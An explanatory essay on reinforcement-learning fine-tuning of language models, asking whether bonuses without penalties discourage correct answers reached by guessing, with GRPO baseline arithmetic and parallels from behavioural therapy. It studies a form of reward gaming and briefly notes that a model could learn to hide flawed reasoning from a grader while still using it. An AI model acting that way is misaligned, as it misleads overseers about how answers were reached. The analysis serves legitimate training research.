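# Reward without penalties: which bad reasoning habits survive fine-tuning

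## What reward, penalty and no reward mean

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it for fine-tuning, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text, mainly to improve how models work through problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Some developers also score the reasoning that leads to the answer, and they then have to decide whether to subtract points for bad reasoning or only add points for good reasoning.

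Suppose a model often guesses an answer and writes a justification afterwards, and the guesses are often right. If training adds a reward for better reasoning but no penalty for guessing, a guess still earns the same reward as before. It isn't obvious whether the habit will fade or survive, because that depends on details of the training that the words "reward" and "penalty" often don't specify.

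### One problem, three attempts

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of faulty reasoning in this kind of training, gives a good example. A problem asks for the number k in the equation x³ − (k + 1)x² + kx + 12 = 0, given that subtracting 2 from each of the three roots, cubing the results and adding them up gives −18. Algebra reduces this to k³ − 6k² + 12k − 35 = 0, which can be rewritten as (k − 2)³ = 27. So k − 2 is 3, and k is 5.

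We can compare three attempts at this problem. The sound attempt does the algebra above. The guessed attempt is a real output from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The model mistakenly wrote 24k instead of 12k, then tried k = 5 in the faulty equation and got 60 instead of 0. It wrote that this could not be right, but still gave 5 as its final answer. (A smoother guessed attempt would settle on 5 at the start and write steps that seem to lead to it.) The wrong attempt, invented here for comparison, makes the same mistake but solves the faulty equation and answers roughly 2.25.

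A program that checks whether the final answer is 5 gives the sound attempt and the guessed attempt the same reward, and gives the wrong attempt no reward. This is a little perverse, because the wrong attempt's answer at least follows from the equation above it, while the guessed attempt's answer contradicts its working.

The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt that the model samples, including the reasoning and the answer. The written reasoning is called the chain of thought. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the typical values as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. When a program can check the answers automatically, this kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning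 via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Ding and colleagues call a rollout like the guessed attempt a flawed positive, meaning that the final answer is correct but at least one step is logically invalid.

A process reward goes to individual steps of the reasoning. The distinction between process and outcome rewards is older than RLVR. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared them and argued that they mostly agree in mathematics, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. It expected less agreement in other fields. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) pointed out that checking only final answers lets through right answers reached by incorrect reasoning, though it added that its own set of mathematics problems arguably exaggerates this weakness.

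### Reinforcement, extinction and punishment

Operant psychology already has terms for most of this. It studies how the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs later, and it defines its terms by that change. A consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent is reinforcement, and one that makes it less frequent is punishment, whether or not it is painful. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a review of criticisms of behavioural therapy for autistic people, gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passer-by call this inconsiderate. The remark counts as punishment only if the driver parks that way less often afterwards.

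Under this definition, a score of −1 is a punishment if the language model rollouts that receive it become rarer, not because the score is negative. By the same test, a score of 0 can also be a punishment.

Extinction is the procedure of no longer rewarding a behaviour that used to earn a reward, and also the decline in the behaviour that follows. In a simple example, Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, had students press a sensor with the left thumb for points worth a cent each. Then, for five minutes, the presses earned nothing, though the set-up stayed the same.

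Punishment usually leaves the reward in place. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats press a lever for alcohol or cocaine. Under extinction the drug stops coming, while under punishment it still comes but some presses also bring an electric shock. The rats press less in both cases, but Marchant and colleagues argue that extinction teaches them that pressing brings nothing, while punishment teaches them that it also brings a shock.

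To put guessing on extinction, a developer would have to stop rewarding right answers that came from guesses. To punish guessing as the rats were punished, the developer would keep the reward and add a deduction. With a bonus that only sound reasoning earns, guessing still earns the same outcome reward but sound reasoning now earns more, so the bonus is neither extinction nor punishment. Psychologists call this differential reinforcement, which means rewarding a chosen alternative more than the unwanted behaviour, whether or not the unwanted behaviour is still rewarded.

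Psychology doesn't give a single answer on whether a missing bonus counts as a punishment. In *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) call it negative punishment when a reward fails to arrive only if the animal responds, and extinction when it fails to arrive whatever the animal does. On that reading, a bonus that disappears whenever the model guesses looks like negative punishment. But *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* disputes the label, reporting that a puff of air clearly punished an action, while the loss of a reward was easier to understand as positive reinforcement for "doing nothing".

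This dispute may not matter much for a language model. An animal can sit still, but a model given a problem has to produce some output, and the probabilities of all its possible outputs add up to one. Making guesses less likely is therefore the same change as making everything else more likely. How far a missing bonus moves those probabilities, if at all, does matter.

### The trouble with "negative reinforcement"

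The phrase "negative reinforcement" causes confusion between the two fields. In psychology, it means making a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant after the behaviour occurs. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) explains that "negative" refers to this removal. If a tiger lunges at the fence and the keeper backs off, the retreat reinforces the lunging.

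Some machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" to mean what psychologists call punishment, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in psychology. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use it to mean penalizing incorrect responses, which makes those responses rarer. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that negative reinforcement lowers the scores a model gives to the words in its incorrect solutions.

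Heidenreich and Pedersen complain that animal trainers, like engineers, mix up the two terms, and *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* reports a long-running debate over whether to keep the positive and negative labels. For language models, it is safer to say "penalizing wrong answers", or "negative-only training" when the model learns only from its incorrect rollouts.

### Three things "never penalized" can mean

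A developer who says that bad reasoning is never penalized may mean one of three things. The first is that no reward is below zero. The second is that the grader gives credit for good steps but has no way to mark bad ones, so a bad step counts the same as a missing one. The third is that only successful rollouts are used in the update, when the training algorithm changes the model. People easily confuse these meanings, and the attempts at the cubic show how much they can differ.

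Start with the numbers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems and gave each step of its reasoning 1 if it matched the reference calculation and 0 if it did not. No step could score below zero. The total, however, was the share of steps that were correct. Suppose the guessed attempt has six steps, of which four are right. It earns 4/6, or about 0.67. Delete the two bad steps and it earns 4/4, which is 1. The bad steps cost a third of the reward without a single negative number appearing anywhere. If the scheme had added up the credits instead, the attempt would have earned 4 with the bad steps or without them, and the bad steps really would have been free. (Palandye and colleagues also took something off for chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference, so their scheme contained an open penalty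 too.)

The scoring rule in *FAPO* can also be described as either a penalty or a bonus. With its default setting, a fully correct rollout gets 1, a flawed positive gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1, so the guessed attempt never receives a negative score. Ding and colleagues still rightly call the rule a penalty, because a separate grading model has to find the flaw and the rule takes a point off for it. If 1 were added to every score, the sound attempt would get 2, the guessed attempt 1 and the wrong attempt 0, and the rule could be described as an outcome reward with a bonus for clean reasoning. The gaps between the scores would stay the same, so the two versions are equivalent for an algorithm that subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of a group of rollouts, before each update.

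*VeriLogic* (2026) is a current example of a bonus without a deduction. It trains models to judge whether a statement can be derived and to support the judgement with a proof that a program checks. When the judgement is correct but the proof fails, the model keeps its credit for the judgement and gets 0 for the proof. Under such a rule, the guessed attempt would get credit for the answer 5 but none for the algebra.

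The sign of a score does not show whether it affects the update. Zhu and colleagues score correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1, but in one version of their training they update the model only on its correct rollouts, so the −1 has no effect. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, and in one version removes every rollout that scored 1, so the model learns only from those that scored 0.

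None of this discourages the guess when the score depends only on the answer. The guessed attempt and the sound one both count as successes, so an update restricted to successes treats them the same. The reward-only scheme is meant to separate them by giving a bonus for good intermediate behaviour and nothing for bad, with no negative scores. That doesn't specify how the bonuses add up or what the training algorithm does with the total, and both can determine whether training reinforces the guess.

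One reason a developer might avoid penalties on reasoning is that graders make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that many of the models they tried as graders treated trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. A developer may not want such a grader to take points off valid derivations, although wrongly withholding a bonus can do similar damage if the algorithm compares rollouts with one another.

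The other reason for not using penalties is that a grader can penalize only what it finds in the text, so a model may learn to stop writing down its bad reasoning while continuing to do it. In the guessed attempt, the model writes that 5 does not satisfy the equation. Training could easily remove that line without removing the guess.

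## How a baseline turns missing reward into a penalty

A guess that earns a full point can still become rarer in training if the other attempts earn more on average. A simplified model with three possible attempts is enough to show when this happens. Suppose that on the cubic problem it produces the guessed attempt with probability 0.5, the sound attempt with probability 0.2 and the wrong attempt with probability 0.3. An outcome reward gives them 1, 1 and 0. A real model can write an enormous number of attempts, and they aren't independent of one another.

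### The update rule

A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of option i, the probability of that option is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising one logit makes that option more likely and all the others less likely. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

Training moves the logits. The basic rule is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks with random outputs. After an output earns a reward r, each adjustable number w in the network changes by

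Δw = α × (r − B) × ∂ln p/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and B is the baseline. The last factor gives the direction in which changing w makes the output more likely. The difference r − B is the advantage. The update makes the output more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

When every option has its own logit, the last factor is 1 − p for the sampled option's logit and −p for each other option's logit, where p is that option's probability. So if the model samples the guess and there is no baseline, the guess's logit rises by 0.5α, the sound attempt's falls by 0.2α and the wrong attempt's falls by 0.3α. If it samples the wrong attempt, no logit changes, because the reward is 0.

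The baseline is now the average reward, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The guess and the sound attempt both have an advantage of +0.3, and the wrong attempt has −0.7. The table gives the changes to the three logits, without α, in the order guess, sound, wrong.

| Sampled attempt | Probability | Changes with no baseline | Changes with baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | +0.50, −0.20, −0.30 | +0.15, −0.06, −0.09 |
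| Sound | 0.2 | −0.50, +0.80, −0.30 | −0.15, +0.24, −0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.35, +0.14, −0.49 |
| Weighted average | | +0.15, +0.06, −0.21 | +0.15, +0.06, −0.21 |

The averages are identical even though the individual rows differ a lot. Williams proved that the averages match for any baseline that doesn't depend on the output just sampled. The baseline changes the average update only by B times the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

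So a baseline doesn't change the average update. Without one, a score of 0 has no effect, and the wrong attempt becomes rarer only because rewarded attempts become more likely. With a baseline of 0.7, a score of 0 directly makes the wrong attempt less likely, so the missing reward acts as a penalty on that individual sample.

### What a finite number of samples does

Each training update is based on a limited number of attempts rather than the average over all possible ones, and it changes which attempts the model samples next. Without a baseline, if the model happens to sample the same rewarded option several times in a row, that option becomes more likely each time, even if a better one exists.

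Williams discusses a pure example of learning without penalties, an older algorithm called linear reward-inaction. When one of two actions earns a reward, the algorithm makes that action more likely, and when an action earns nothing, it changes nothing. It moves towards the better action on average and always settles on a single action, but there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. Williams compares it to a random walk that drifts one way but has an absorbing barrier at each end. When the two actions have fixed rewards, a baseline between those rewards removes the problem. Sampling the better action then makes it more likely and sampling the worse one makes it less likely, so every update favors the better action.

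Baselines do more than reduce the random variation of the updates, which is the traditional explanation for their usefulness. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction*, using a problem with three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that started with about a 0.6% probability of choosing the best one. They compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the variance-minimizing value, which give updates with the same variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option, but with the lower one some runs settled on the option worth 0.7. Chung and colleagues call the behaviour under the lower baseline committal. Most sampled options have a positive advantage, so the policy keeps repeating whatever it has already done.

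They also tried two options worth 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1. Subtracting this baseline adds 1 to each reward, so the policy was reinforced for whichever option it sampled, including the worse one. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5% got stuck on the worse option at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the average reward makes a good baseline. Suppose a policy samples the same mediocre option again and again. Without a baseline, that option's logit keeps rising in steps that never shrink below a fixed size, and the probability of everything else shrinks exponentially, so the policy may never sample anything else. With the average reward as the baseline, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the mediocre option takes over, because the average approaches that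 option's reward. The other options then lose probability slowly enough that the policy eventually samples them again. Once it samples a better one often enough, the average rises above the mediocre option's reward, and the mediocre option starts to lose probability even though its reward hasn't changed.

A developer who gives a bonus for sound reasoning would hope for that last step, but it can take a long time. In a simulation by Mei and colleagues with 20 options, the best option was worth about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95. The policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the runner-up and took about eight million updates to move away from it.

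Most of these results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant of the update that divides by the probability of the sampled option and so takes very large steps on rare ones. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found that the ordinary softmax gradient commits to a repeated option much more slowly, at a rate the natural gradient reaches only with a baseline. Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result in favour of the ordinary gradient for the problem with two options. They also saw committal and non-committal behaviour with the ordinary gradient, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to language models, though the percentages of stuck runs probably don't.

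More basically, a baseline only helps the policy choose between options that earn different amounts. The guess and the sound attempt both earn 1 for the answer 5, so no baseline can penalize the guess while rewarding the sound attempt.

### The group average in GRPO

Language models solve many different problems, and an average reward that is normal for an easy problem would be excellent for a hard one. The baseline therefore has to fit the problem. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts on the same problem and uses their average reward instead. This saves a lot of computation, since the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The advantage of rollout i is

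Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than the older methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts for the same problem.

In a group of ten rollouts that matches the probabilities exactly, five are correct guesses, two are sound attempts and three are wrong. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. If the developer scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, the mean falls to 0.4 and the standard deviation doubles, but the advantages stay the same. Choosing 0 over −1 to avoid penalties therefore doesn't change the update.

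(The group average isn't quite a baseline in Williams's sense, because it includes the reward of the rollout it applies to. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update, by a factor of 7/8 for groups of eight. The full GRPO objective also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it often includes a charge for drifting away from the original model.)

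Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage, so the arithmetic below mostly leaves it out.

### The commoner of two equal habits grows faster

The average push on an option's logit is the option's probability times its advantage. This is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the guess and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the sound attempt. Both earn the same reward, but the model samples the guess two and a half times as often. The gap is even larger in probability. After one small step, the guess's probability has risen almost nine times as much as the sound attempt's, mostly at the expense of wrong answers.

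Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. The logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities changes at the rate

p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

which is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 in the example. With equal advantages, the likelier option always pulls ahead. In one of their tests, on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on just one of them.

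Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach the same conclusion for GRPO. They treat each option as a cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy, which is also a natural way to read "guess" and "sound" here. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated probability on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, small chance differences in sampling determined which correct output GRPO favored.

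Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially. That seems too strong for rewards of 1 and 0. The advantage of a correct answer is then the share of wrong answers, so the ratio grows at the rate p(wrong) × (p(guess) − p(sound)). This rate shrinks as the model stops making mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation slows the shrinking but doesn't prevent it. Once every attempt is correct, all the advantages are zero and the mixture stops changing. Lochab and colleagues prove a version of this result, showing that any policy that produces only correct outputs already has the highest possible expected reward, whatever the mixture. So the guess can end up with most of the probability but not all of it, and its final share depends on how common it was at the start and how many mistakes the model had to eliminate.

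Both papers propose ways to stop the more common solution from displacing the others, but neither would get rid of guessing. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which leads to probabilities in proportion to the rewards. If each method counts as an outcome, guessing and sound reasoning would each end up at 50%. Lochab and colleagues add a term that favours an even spread over correct solutions, but a program that checks only the answer counts the guess as correct. Both approaches would protect the rarer habit equally well whether it was sound reasoning or guessing.

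### Adding a bonus for sound steps

If the sound attempt earns an extra 0.5 for its steps, the rewards become 1 for the guess, 1.5 for the sound attempt and 0 for the wrong one, and the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The guess's advantage falls from +0.3 to +0.2, although its reward hasn't changed. The sound attempt's advantage rises to +0.7. Multiplying each advantage by the attempt's probability gives a push of 0.10 for the guess and 0.14 for the sound attempt.

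The sound method's logit now grows faster than guessing's, so the ratio of their probabilities shifts toward the sound method. But training still reinforces guessing. At first, guessing even gains more percentage points than the sound method, because it starts with a larger share and both gain probability as the wrong attempts lose it.

In this example, sound reasoning starts to catch up only when the bonus exceeds about 0.35. With a bonus of 0.2, the pushes are 0.13 for the guess and 0.092 for the sound attempt, so the more common habit grows faster even though it receives less reward.

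### When does guessing get a negative advantage?

Call the bonus b. The average reward is then

p(guess) + (1 + b) × p(sound) = 1 − p(wrong) + b × p(sound)

The guess still earns 1, so its advantage is

A(guess) = p(wrong) − b × p(sound)

Wrong answers lower the average reward, and bonuses raise it. The guess's advantage is negative only if the bonus b is larger than p(wrong)/p(sound). Here that ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the bonus for the steps would have to be more than one and a half times the reward for the answer.

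Suppose instead that the developer subtracts a penalty L from guesses and pays no bonus. The rewards are 1 − L, 1 and 0, the average is 1 − p(wrong) − L × p(guess), and the guess's advantage is

A(guess) = p(wrong) − L × (1 − p(guess))

This is negative if L is larger than p(wrong)/(1 − p(guess)), which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 here.

It looks as if the penalty is much more efficient, since 0.6 does the work of 1.5. Under GRPO this is mostly an illusion of units. Dividing all the rewards by the same number has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with them. Divide the rewards 1, 1 + b and 0 by 1 + b, and they become 1/(1 + b), 1 and 0. That is exactly a penalty of

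L = b / (1 + b)

The bonus of 0.5 from the example is equivalent to a penalty of one third, and a bonus of 1.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.6. A reward-only scheme of this kind can therefore imitate any penalty smaller than the whole reward for a correct answer. But no bonus can make a guess that reaches the right answer score as low as a wrong answer, because that takes a penalty of at least 1.

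The thresholds also move during training, as three mixtures of attempts show.

| Guess, sound, wrong | Bonus needed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 (the example) | above 1.5 | above 0.6 |
| 0.65, 0.05, 0.30 (sound attempts rare) | above 6 | above 0.86 |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 (wrong attempts rare) | above 0.14 | above 0.125 |

In the last row, the original bonus of 0.5 is more than enough to make a guess's advantage negative. The average reward is 1.125, so a guess that earns its full point has an advantage of −0.125, even though its reward includes no penalty. As wrong answers disappear, fewer attempts score below the guess, until it is compared only with attempts that score higher.

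If we follow the average updates in small steps from the original mixture, with the bonus at 0.5, guessing first rises from 50% to about 55% of attempts. Its advantage reaches zero when about 30% of attempts are sound and 15% are wrong. After that, training makes guessing less common. A developer who stopped the run early would correctly conclude that the bonus had made guessing slightly more common.

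The division by the standard deviation does matter in groups with no wrong answers. In a group of eight correct guesses and two sound attempts, a bonus of 0.5 for the sound attempts gives a mean reward of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so each guess gets an advantage of −0.5 and each sound attempt gets +2. A bonus of 0.01 gives the same advantages, because the bonus cancels out of the formula. Some versions add a small constant to the denominator, but it matters only for even smaller bonuses. So once a model gets every answer right, even a tiny bonus for sound attempts substantially penalizes guessing.

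All this requires that the model still samples sound attempts, because if a group contains none, the bonus has no effect on the average.

Ding and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for their penalty on flawed positives. They score wrong answers −1, so the gap between right and wrong is 2 instead of 1 and the threshold doubles to 2 × p(wrong)/(p(sound) + p(wrong)). Their default penalty of 1 therefore gives flawed positives a negative advantage only once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. In the running example, the probability of a sound attempt is 0.2 and that of a wrong one is 0.3, so training would still reinforce guessing for now, even with this explicit penalty. Ding and colleagues want this delay because, they argue, a weak model benefits early on from flawed routes to the right answer, and training should discourage those routes once the model can do better.

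### What shared weights change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same weights produce every token of every attempt on every problem, so it has no separate logit for "guess". Williams's result about averages still holds, because it covers any adjustable number in the network, but the formula of probability times advantage and the exact thresholds no longer apply.

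One complication is that attempts overlap. The sound and the guessed solution to the cubic may begin with the same algebra, and both end in 5. With a single reward for the whole rollout, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so rewarding a sound attempt also encourages the parts that it shares with the guess. At the points where attempts diverge, the competition is close to that of the simple model. Zhu and colleagues calculate that rewarding a sampled token raises its logit and lowers those of all the alternatives at that point, including tokens that could have begun another correct solution. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that GRPO needs a different implementation when the rewards go to individual steps. The thresholds above assume that the developer adds the bonus to the reward for the whole attempt.)

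Habits also carry over between problems, while GRPO calculates its baseline for each problem separately. On an easy problem with the mixture from the last row of the table and a bonus of 0.5, the average push on guessing is 0.6 × (−0.125) = −0.075. On a hard problem that the model never solves soundly, where 30% of its attempts are lucky guesses and 70% are wrong, a lucky guess has an advantage of +0.7 and the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21. If the same weights control guessing on both problems, the two pushes add up to +0.135, and the model may guess more often even on the easy problem, where guessing has a negative advantage. A bonus large enough for most of the problems in a training set can therefore still fail to discourage guessing overall, though how strongly real models transfer the habit in this way has to be measured.

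## Extinction needs the reward to stop

A language model that guesses its way to correct answers is like a child who hits people and gets attention for it, in that both are rewarded for the behaviour. Therapists often teach such children a better way to get what they want, and have tried this both with and without cutting off the reward for the old behaviour. The old behaviour mostly survives when both are rewarded equally, but it often declines, though not in everyone, when the new one is rewarded a good deal more.

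### What happens when a reward stops

When a familiar reward stops coming, people may keep trying at first, sometimes harder or faster than before. Psychologists call this brief increase an extinction burst. After a while people try less, and eventually hardly at all.

Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026), in *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction*, put 90 adults with disabilities through this sequence. Almost all of them rolled a die repeatedly for a snack or some music. The researchers first gradually raised the amount of work required for each reward until the person stopped. They then ran sessions with a fixed requirement, such as six rolls per reward. Finally, they let each person earn one last reward, stopped the rewards, and waited until the rolling had fallen to a tenth or less of its earlier rate for ten minutes or the person wanted to leave. People who had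 been willing to do more work for a reward tended to keep rolling for longer, but none of the statistical models explained more than 30% of the differences between people.

Extinction bursts are even harder to predict. Lambert and colleagues write that little is known about why they happen, and that worries about extinction's side effects don't fit well with how unreliably those effects appear. Bursts also seem to be short. Alessandri and Lattal, who studied the students pressing a sensor for cents, count a burst when students press harder in the first minute without pay than in the last minute with pay. In one of their earlier experiments, which used a similar procedure, bursts became less likely after the first 30 seconds.

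In the dice experiment, Lambert and colleagues counted how many rewards each person would have expected during extinction but didn't get. Someone who had been earning a snack for every four rolls and then rolled 20 more times for nothing had missed five. By the same measure, a language model that guesses 5 on the cubic problem and gets full credit has missed none, so its guessing habit isn't under extinction, however much the developer rewards other behaviour. Guesses go unrewarded only when the answer is wrong, regardless of the reasoning.

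Extinction also works differently in a model, even when a developer does stop the reward. If every rollout in a GRPO group is a guess and guesses no longer earn reward, they all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward doesn't change the model. The habit declines only if some other rollout in the group scores higher. The update rule also has no equivalent of an extinction burst, because a rollout with the lowest score in its group never has a positive advantage.

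### Teaching a better way to ask

The closest test with people comes from functional communication training, a treatment for severe problem behaviour such as aggression and self-injury, mostly in children with autism or intellectual disabilities. *Functional Communication Training* (Fisher, Greer and Fuhrman, 2015), a manual for therapists, describes the procedure. The therapist first finds out what the child gets from the behaviour, which might be attention, a toy or a break from schoolwork. A child who hits people to get attention then learns to say "Play with me, please", and the adults respond every time. They also stop responding to the hitting, so the standard treatment combines a new way to earn the same reward with extinction of the old behaviour.

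A reward-only scheme has just the first half of this. It pays for sound reasoning, and it goes on paying for guesses.

*Effectiveness of Functional Communication Training With and Without Extinction and Punishment* (Hagopian, Fisher and colleagues, 1998) covered 21 inpatients with severe problem behaviour. In 11 of these cases, the patient could get the same thing either by asking or by the problem behaviour. None of the 11 reached a 90% reduction in problem behaviour, and on average it rose by 17.4%, according to the summary in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* (MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall, 2024).

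Extinction helped a lot but was often not enough. Nearly half of the treatments reached a 90% reduction when the therapists added extinction, compared with all of them when they added punishment.

The average rise of 17.4% probably doesn't mean much, since a few large increases among the 11 people could produce it. Patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, and inpatients tend to be the hardest cases, so the exact success rates may not apply to anyone else. But if a second way of getting the reward were enough to displace the first, at least a few of the 11 should have nearly stopped the problem behaviour, and none did.

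A later paper, *Functional communication training with and without alternative reinforcement and punishment*, analysed 58 treatments from more recent cases. It found signs that the training works better when therapists also give other rewards, either for other good behaviour or unconditionally, and when they signal when asking will work and when it won't. The signals matter because parents can't respond to every request forever, so therapists eventually have to reward asking less often. Problem behaviour often returns at that stage, as it did in 19 of the 25 cases that Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018) examined. The paper warns against comparing its results directly with those from 1998, so it doesn't show how much the extra rewards could do in place of extinction.

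### When the old behaviour pays only sometimes

Guessing earns a reward only some of the time, because guesses are sometimes wrong. In *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002) tested a similar arrangement on three children with severe intellectual disabilities. Roger, ten, hit and shoved people to get a dish scrubber he liked. Gary, nine, attacked people to get out of tasks. Jennifer, ten, threw things to get out of tasks and to get attention.

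During the training, problem behaviour still earned the reward about once in every eight attempts for Roger and Gary, and once in every six for Jennifer. The researchers chose these rates because teachers who can't ignore the behaviour completely might manage similar ones. Asking for the reward, with a clap for Roger or a touch on a card for the other two, worked every time, so each request was six to eight times as likely to be rewarded as each attempt at problem behaviour.

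It worked for Roger, who hit less and clapped more. It failed for Gary, whose aggression stayed high through 24 sessions. He learned to use the card only after the therapist stopped giving him breaks for aggression. Jennifer's throwing stayed high through 27 sessions. Extinction didn't help at first, because she still got a short break while the therapist fetched the materials she had thrown out of reach. Her throwing declined only when the therapist physically blocked it.

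Jennifer's case shows how hard it can be to stop a reward. Fisher and colleagues generally advise against this kind of training when the behaviour produces its own reward, as head-banging does if the child likes the sensation, because no therapist can withhold it. Therapists can withhold other rewards, but doing so is hard on everyone involved. If a child bites to escape schoolwork, for example, extinction means carrying on with the schoolwork while the child bites. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) nevertheless note earlier evidence that treatments for this kind of behaviour sometimes need extinction to be fully effective. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* reports that some autism rights activists object to extinction on the grounds that it can cause trauma.

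A developer doesn't face these problems, since a program can withhold a reward from a model without anyone being bitten. The difficulty is recognising when the model has guessed, because a checker that sees only the final answer rewards every correct guess, much as the thrown materials rewarded Jennifer.

Kelley and colleagues caution that longer training without extinction might also have worked for Gary and Jennifer. We can learn little from one success and two failures about how common each result is. But the failures do show that a large advantage for the better behaviour is not always enough if the learner hardly ever tries it.

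### When the better behaviour earns more

MacNaul and colleagues had more success. They worked with four autistic children, aged two to ten, in the children's homes. Roberto hit and kicked, Dominick pulled people's clothing and Maggie screamed, all to get toys or similar things. Leo bit people to get out of reading. Each child learned to ask for what they wanted, in words or by handing over a picture card. Throughout the study, problem behaviour and asking both earned a reward every time. Only the size, speed and quality of the rewards changed.

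The researchers first offered each child pairs of options, such as a long turn with a dull toy and a short turn with a favourite one, to find out which feature mattered most. Speed mattered most to Dominick, and the length of the turn mattered least. He then went through the three arrangements in the table.

| Arrangement | Pulling clothing earned | Handing over the card earned |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 seconds of play at once | 10 seconds of play after a 40-second wait |
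| Asking earned a longer turn | 10 seconds after a 40-second wait | 35 seconds after a 40-second wait |
| Asking earned a faster turn | 10 seconds after a 40-second wait | 10 seconds at once |

Problem behaviour fell and asking increased in all four children, whether the researchers had changed the feature that mattered most or the one that mattered least. To check that the treatment caused these changes, they started it at different times for Roberto and Dominick and switched Maggie and Leo back to earlier conditions.

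This supports a reward-only scheme less than it seems to, because the rewards in the table changed in two ways at once. Asking started to earn more, and pulling clothes started to earn much less. The same was true of the other three children. Asking never earned any of the four more than the problem behaviour had earned at the start, and it earned as much in only one arrangement, for Maggie. Repeating a problem behaviour could also restart the wait for its reward, which comes close to a penalty. The children's situation was therefore rather different from that of a model whose developer adds a bonus but leaves the reward for guessing unchanged.

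For a model trained with GRPO, this difference matters less than it would for a child. As the arithmetic of baselines showed, a bonus for one behaviour and a suitable deduction from the other give the same advantages once we divide by the standard deviation. The important quantity is the ratio of the rewards. If we count each second of play as a unit of reward, asking for a longer turn earned Dominick 3.5 times as much as pulling clothes. To give sound reasoning the same lead over a correct guess, a developer would have to add a bonus of 2.5 to an outcome reward of 1. For Roberto, whose turns lasted 20 seconds or 5, the matching bonus would be 3. These bonuses are five and six times the 0.5 used in the cubic example. Nobody knows whether seconds of play work like points of reward, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

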